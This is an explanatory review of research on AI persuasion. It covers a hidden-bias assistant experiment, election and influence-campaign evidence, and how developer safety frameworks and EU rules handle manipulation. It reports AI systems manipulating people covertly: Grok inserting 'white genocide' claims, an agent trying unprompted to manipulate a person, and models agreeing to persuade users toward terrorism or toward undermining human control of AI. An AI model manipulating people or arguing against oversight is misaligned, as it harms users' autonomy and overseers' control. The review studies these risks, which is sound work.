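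Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them about ten times as much, by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed support by about 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points.

This is partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden persuasion group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Other political subjects would have given it fewer chances to persuade, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%.

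The researchers estimated the effect on users who actually received the arguments by dividing the effect on the whole group (0.034) by the increase in the share of people who received them (51 percentage points). The result, about 0.07, is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users with the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not move any further.

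| People whose opinions the researchers compared | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Had one open conversation, measured straight afterwards | 0.36 |
| Received hidden persuasion and had an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Received hidden persuasion at any time | 0.07 |
| Everyone in the hidden persuasion group | 0.034 |

The table suggests that three things contributed to the tenfold difference. About half the group never received the arguments, which halves the effect. Fading may account for another factor of two, since the effect was larger in people with a recent opening. The remaining factor of about 2.6 probably reflects weaker messages, because the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The figure for the last 24 hours is the least reliable of the four, because the researchers chose that comparison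 afterwards and users with recent openings may differ from the rest.

Hidden bias was considerably more effective when the subject was certain to come up. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave either a balanced account or one that quietly favoured social media. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

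Users of ordinary chatbots sometimes raise politics themselves. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and politics or social issues in 5.75%. Only about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. At that rate, 100 million conversations would still include about 10,000 such requests.

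An assistant that raises the subject itself gets more chances to persuade users, but they are then more likely to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the behaviour made the news. Users rated even the restrained assistant in the experiment as somewhat more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations on each measure.

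The results may understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade or direct it to biased sources. On the other hand, the participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the assistant more chances than usual to influence them, and opinions about a well-known candidate would probably be harder to change than opinions about basic income.

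### Elections and influence campaigns

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion were already powerful, its effects should be visible, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no sign of it in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and admitted that these were not very effective. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

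This makes a large effect on the elections unlikely but does not rule out a small one. A polling error of four points would easily hide a gain of half a point for Republicans. The advertisements are also a poor test of the ability measured in experiments, because they were videos made with AI, while most of the strong experimental results come from conversations. The low reply rate to campaign chatbots supports Tadepalli's argument better, because those chatbots did try to hold conversations.

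His other main example is foreign propaganda. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence operations that used ChatGPT. The first covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Because that report dates from 2024, it is weak evidence about what operators can do with 2026 models. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued against restrictions on selling Nvidia chips to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind but offers no measurement of their effect.

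*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies, extremists using it to expand their recruitment, and influence operations using it to produce content quickly in many languages. Political campaigns and covert operations also reportedly use AI for text conversations with the public, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, tried and failed to manipulate a real person into helping with its task.

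These cases show that people try to use AI for influence, but not how often they succeed or whether they would have done worse without it. Job applications are also easier to exploit than political messages, because an employer who advertises a vacancy has already agreed to consider what strangers send.

### Forethought's four levels

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, tried to place AI on a human scale while counting evidence from both experiments and the world. The scale has four levels:

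1. the median person
2. the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales
3. the best people, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation
4. superhuman, or meaningfully better than the best people in several important ways

Linch puts current AI between the first two levels, despite its victories over champion debaters. Experiments suggest a higher level, but he gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside experiments. In a December follow-up, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) still puts AI influence well within the human range, but considers it reasonably likely to go well beyond the best people in the near future.

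His lower ranking is compatible with the experimental results because he defines persuasion much more broadly than the experiments do, including capturing attention, building relationships, deceiving people and changing what a whole society believes. An AI system could be far better than any person at arguing about policy in text and still be worse than an ordinary person at keeping a friend's trust for ten years. A single level for all these abilities hides such differences, just as a single intelligence score can hide an AI system's uneven abilities.

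Much of the disagreement between these writers is also about what counts as persuasive ability. Linch includes getting attention, so low reach lowers AI's rank. Simon treats attention as a separate obstacle, so he can call AI very persuasive and still expect it to have limited influence. They would disagree about the facts only if one expected better AI to overcome that obstacle and the other did not.

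### Why the effects could be larger than they look

AI persuasion may lack visible effects because few people have used it well yet. Campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements, while only a few tried conversations, which work better in experiments. Researchers also face ethical limits that a fraudster would ignore. Linch considers the Zurich researchers' covert experiment on Reddit more realistic because it was unethical. These are good reasons to expect improvement, but they don't explain the 1.7% reply rate, since a better argument can't persuade someone who never opens the message.

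Another reply is that successful covert persuasion would go unnoticed. The operations in OpenAI's reports are the ones it caught, and these may be the clumsiest. A person who changes their mind after reading a stranger's comment can't know that an AI wrote it. But this argument is stronger for small effects than for large ones, because polls and election results would probably show a large shift even if nobody knew its cause. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders can detect bias in a widely used chatbot by sending it the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. That would not help them detect persuasion by thousands of fake accounts that seem unrelated.

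Small effects can also matter when they reach enough people. Suppose 40% of voters use the same assistant, and it moves 1% of them from one candidate to another. One candidate gains 0.4 points of the total vote and the other loses 0.4. The margin changes by 0.8 points, which would decide a very close election. A one-point shift is an optimistic assumption for the persuader, though, because it was the estimate for basic income, where opinions were easy to move, and the true effect there could have been zero.

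Some researchers doubt that persuasion can become much stronger. According to Huxiu, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan warned in the *Science* feature that new communication technologies have often caused exaggerated fears. The sociologist Robb Willer suggested that people have studied persuasion for so long that it may already be closer to its maximum effectiveness than its minimum. Even if Willer is right about a single conversation, an AI could gain influence by having more conversations, or by having them when people are ready to decide.

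Shopping provides many such moments. The *Science* feature describes an experiment in which an AI quietly promoted one of two books, and 68% of participants chose it. If half would have chosen it anyway, the AI changed the choice of 18% of participants. Someone who asks an assistant which book to buy is already paying attention to it and usually has no strong opinion to defend, so this kind of influence avoids the two main obstacles to political persuasion.

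Companion chatbots, which some people use for friendship or romance, may have a similar advantage. In human relationships, messages from someone familiar can be unusually persuasive. Velez and colleagues tested a general assistant that people had used for only four weeks before the persuasion began, so their result is weak evidence about a companion that someone has confided in for a year.

A company that runs a popular assistant already has the audience that campaigns have to pay for. In the paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that such a company could gain influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. They also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which cheap AI persuaders help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. Groups that already have supporters willing to read their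 messages would benefit most, since AI could encourage those supporters to act.

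## Persuasion in safety frameworks and regulation

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. The developers largely agree about help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not about persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind started tracking it five months later.

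### OpenAI's move to usage rules

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI graded each risk from Low to Critical and promised not to release a model still rated High after safeguards. For persuasion, a model reached Medium if it was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and High if it was as persuasive as someone who changes opinion across a country. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the definition of Critical, a model able "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests.

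The Medium and High levels therefore compared models with people, while Critical described an outcome. OpenAI's percentile from r/ChangeMyView was part of this system and helped the company rate o1 below High.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is in neither this list nor the research categories that OpenAI announced for risks it doesn't yet track, such as sandbagging and autonomous replication. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion doesn't meet its new criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI includes only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

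Severity is the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that swung a national election would not meet this definition unless the result led to harm on that scale. The definition is a choice about which harms count, and evidence about persuasion can't show whether that choice is right.

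The evidence on irreversibility is mixed. In the contests with human persuaders, most of AI's effect on opinions faded within months, which supports OpenAI's position. But a vote or bank transfer still stands after the person has changed their mind back.

OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Concern therefore depends on how someone uses a model rather than on how persuasive the model is. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change, including an objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection is especially relevant to persuasion because training a model to persuade can, on its own, make it considerably more persuasive.

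### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025). It set a critical capability level, the point at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this would reasonably lead to severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

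The level depends on whether someone could plausibly use the model to cause severe harm, so a model could out-argue every living debater without reaching it.

Before public release, a model that reaches the level needs safeguards and a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict protection against model theft, because harm from manipulation develops slowly and society can defend itself. The April version also introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. That tier covers CBRN threats and a model's ability to evade oversight, but not manipulation.

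Google DeepMind tests manipulation separately from general capability, but uses general capability to help decide when to run the tests. To judge whether a new version of a model needs a full reassessment, staff consider factors such as its size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run shorter versions of the manipulation tests. These are important because persuasiveness can differ a lot between two versions of the same size, as it did with GPT-4o.

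### What Google DeepMind's tests have found

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Some talked with a model that had been told to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers compared changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, but the researchers found no significant difference in how effective the two models were.

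The results are odds ratios, which don't show on their own how many people a model persuades. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives 0.9, meaning 47% of the people who talked with the model changed their minds. If only 5% of the readers did, the same ratio would give 16%.

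Both models stayed below the "alert threshold", which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Google DeepMind doesn't state the threshold in either document, so outsiders can't tell how far below it 3.6 is. The comparison is with flashcards, so the result doesn't measure how the models compare with human persuaders.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiment was too small to show that Gemini 3 Pro was no more effective than its predecessor. On one measure, the estimated odds of a person switching sides had more than doubled. As a hypothetical example, suppose each model talked with 210 people and the older one made 5% of them switch. Doubling the odds would raise this to 9.5%, or 20 people instead of about 10, and that difference would not be statistically significant. Kowal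 and colleagues consider a real increase the most likely explanation. That goes a little far, since they single out a measure with a large change, but they are right that the experiment could easily have missed a real increase.

A much larger project, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), later tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked with a model that had the hidden goal but instructions not to deceive, and a third group read cards. After at least five exchanges with the model, or after reading the cards, people restated their opinion and chose whether to commit to an action and whether to commit money.

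The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but results differed between topics and between countries. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that it was least effective on health and that success on one topic did not predict success on another. A developer that tests only political persuasion therefore learns little about how persuasive its model is when giving financial advice.

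Akbulut and colleagues also found that the number of manipulative techniques a model used did not consistently predict how many people it persuaded. Counting these techniques in transcripts takes little effort, but it can't replace experiments with people. Even in the experiments, some people may have changed their minds because of honest arguments in the same conversation rather than manipulation.

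Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assesses harmful manipulation as a separate risk. Its part on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and CBRN threats, but none on manipulation.

### Anthropic and xAI

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for help with CBRN weapons and for automating AI research, but not for persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but considered the ability too poorly understood for a firm commitment.

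Anthropic has studied related behaviour as a question of alignment, meaning whether a model's conduct matches what its developers intend. In a 2025 system card, it examined deception, hidden goals and blackmail. These evaluations test whether a model will mislead or pressure people, and an extremely persuasive model could pass all of them.

xAI is closer to Google DeepMind. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation together with CBRN threats and cybersecurity, as abilities that people can use for good or harm.

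### The European rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices, including subliminal techniques. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the prohibition applies only where these practices cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The rule covers what someone does with an AI system, whatever the system's general abilities.

The second way concerns the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signatories define their own measurable risk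 tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and the Code does not specify a human percentile or an effect size for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, so they have to assess manipulation for the EU even without a threshold for it in their main frameworks. Both companies have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations in the EU and California, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A developer's framework hosted by METR (2025) is built around the same four risks.

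These duties depend on a model's general scale, because the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that Dalmiere and colleagues made more persuasive through training, took less than a tenth of that computation. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, but a model trained only to persuade could be effective without the Commission noticing it.

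| Rules | What triggers concern | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Matching typical writers, then a national figure, then persuading almost anyone | Human comparison, then outcome |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Political campaigning, lobbying and other misuse | Use |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Manipulation that could cause severe additional harm | Outcome, estimated from effect sizes |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Deception or blackmail in tests | Willingness |
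| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative practices likely to cause significant harm | Use and outcome |
| EU Code of Practice | Ability to distort beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or among important decision-makers | Ability, at levels the developer sets |

### The problem with a percentile threshold

A regulator might require extra safeguards for any model above the 95th percentile of expert persuaders. Based on the 2026 contests, AI would probably exceed that threshold if the regulator ranked persuaders by average effect, but fall well below it if the regulator compared single conversations or limited AI to human length and speed. A developer could therefore determine whether a model needed the safeguards by choosing how to run the test.

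A percentile also leaves out most of what determines harm, including how many people listen and what the persuader asks of them. Effect sizes make it harder to hide a trivial advantage behind a high rank, and they can still show progress after a model has beaten everyone. But nobody knows how large an effect in an experiment corresponds to severe harm outside it. Regulators care about harmful outcomes, which researchers can't deliberately produce. Akbulut and colleagues therefore use small, safe decisions as a stand-in, but say it is unclear how well the results carry over.

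### Whether models will try

A model that can persuade people may still refuse to. The Attempt to Persuade Eval from FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, measures how often a model tries to persuade, whether or not the attempt would convince anyone. The test instructs the model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and the user opens the conversation by explaining their own view. Topics range from "cake is better than pie" to terrorist recruitment.

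According to Kowal and colleagues, leading models almost always refuse to help a user commit a serious crime, but many agreed when asked to persuade somebody else to commit one. In the first round of testing, in August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS when told to.

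The February 2026 round tested newer models on clearly harmful topics such as mass murder, human trafficking and child sexual abuse.

| Model | Share of clearly harmful requests attempted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (older) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Almost all |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with two sentences of encouragement removed from the prompt | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, set to reason at length | About 25% |

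GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can train models to refuse these requests. But the two models refused only 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control of AI. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused to promote conspiracies in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than its predecessor but also complied more often, so models don't automatically refuse more as they improve. Google has since released Gemini 4, which these results don't cover.

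Google DeepMind's own report on Gemini 3 Pro is more reassuring. Outside testers sent an earlier version about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. Both results may be right, since a low rate of harmful answers in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. FAR.AI found that models often comply with a request to persuade when they would refuse a direct request for help.

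Someone with access to a model's weights, or in some cases only to a fine-tuning service, can also train away its refusals, as Dalmiere and colleagues did. The model can still persuade afterwards. A test of willingness is therefore much more informative about a model behind a company's own safeguards than about one that anyone can download and alter.

### Whether persuasion needs its own threshold

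The best argument for usage rules is that the same persuasive ability can do both good and harm. A model that can convince someone of a conspiracy theory can also help them abandon one or give up smoking. Restricting the ability itself would remove these benefits. A developer can instead forbid particular uses and train the model to stick to accurate claims, which leaves it few arguments for a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the false beliefs a model had created.

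Usage rules only work if someone enforces them. OpenAI can close the account of a campaign that breaks its rules, but it has no such control over a group running a downloaded model. Monitoring is also harder for persuasion than for weapons, because a persuasive conversation about a petition looks the same whether its purpose is honest or not. And usage rules don't bind the developer, which decides what its own assistant will argue for.

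Supporters of a threshold can point out that persuasion doesn't reliably follow general capability. Changes in training or instructions can sharply alter how persuasive a model is, and a developer that tests only general ability may miss this. Mowshowitz accepts that many of the risks need a society-wide response, but argues that OpenAI should still track them. Such a response would be hard to prepare without measurements of persuasion.

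Opponents can reply that the measurements aren't good enough to justify a fixed limit. Nine automated persuasion tests ranked the same 15 models very differently, and the results of experiments with people vary by topic. This is a strong objection to a single pass mark but a weaker one to testing, because a developer can publish effect sizes for several high-stakes topics without claiming to know exactly where the danger begins.

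The two approaches are also more similar in practice than they sound. When a model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level, the likely safeguards include training it to refuse, monitoring its use and moderating accounts, much the same measures OpenAI already relies on. A threshold adds a duty to measure the ability before release and to justify the decision.

The value of that duty depends on who checks compliance. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed" and judges for itself whether a model has reached the level. It may also count the risk of a release as low if other companies already offer equally capable models with few safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, each could justify releasing its model by pointing to the others', and the threshold would not restrain any of them.
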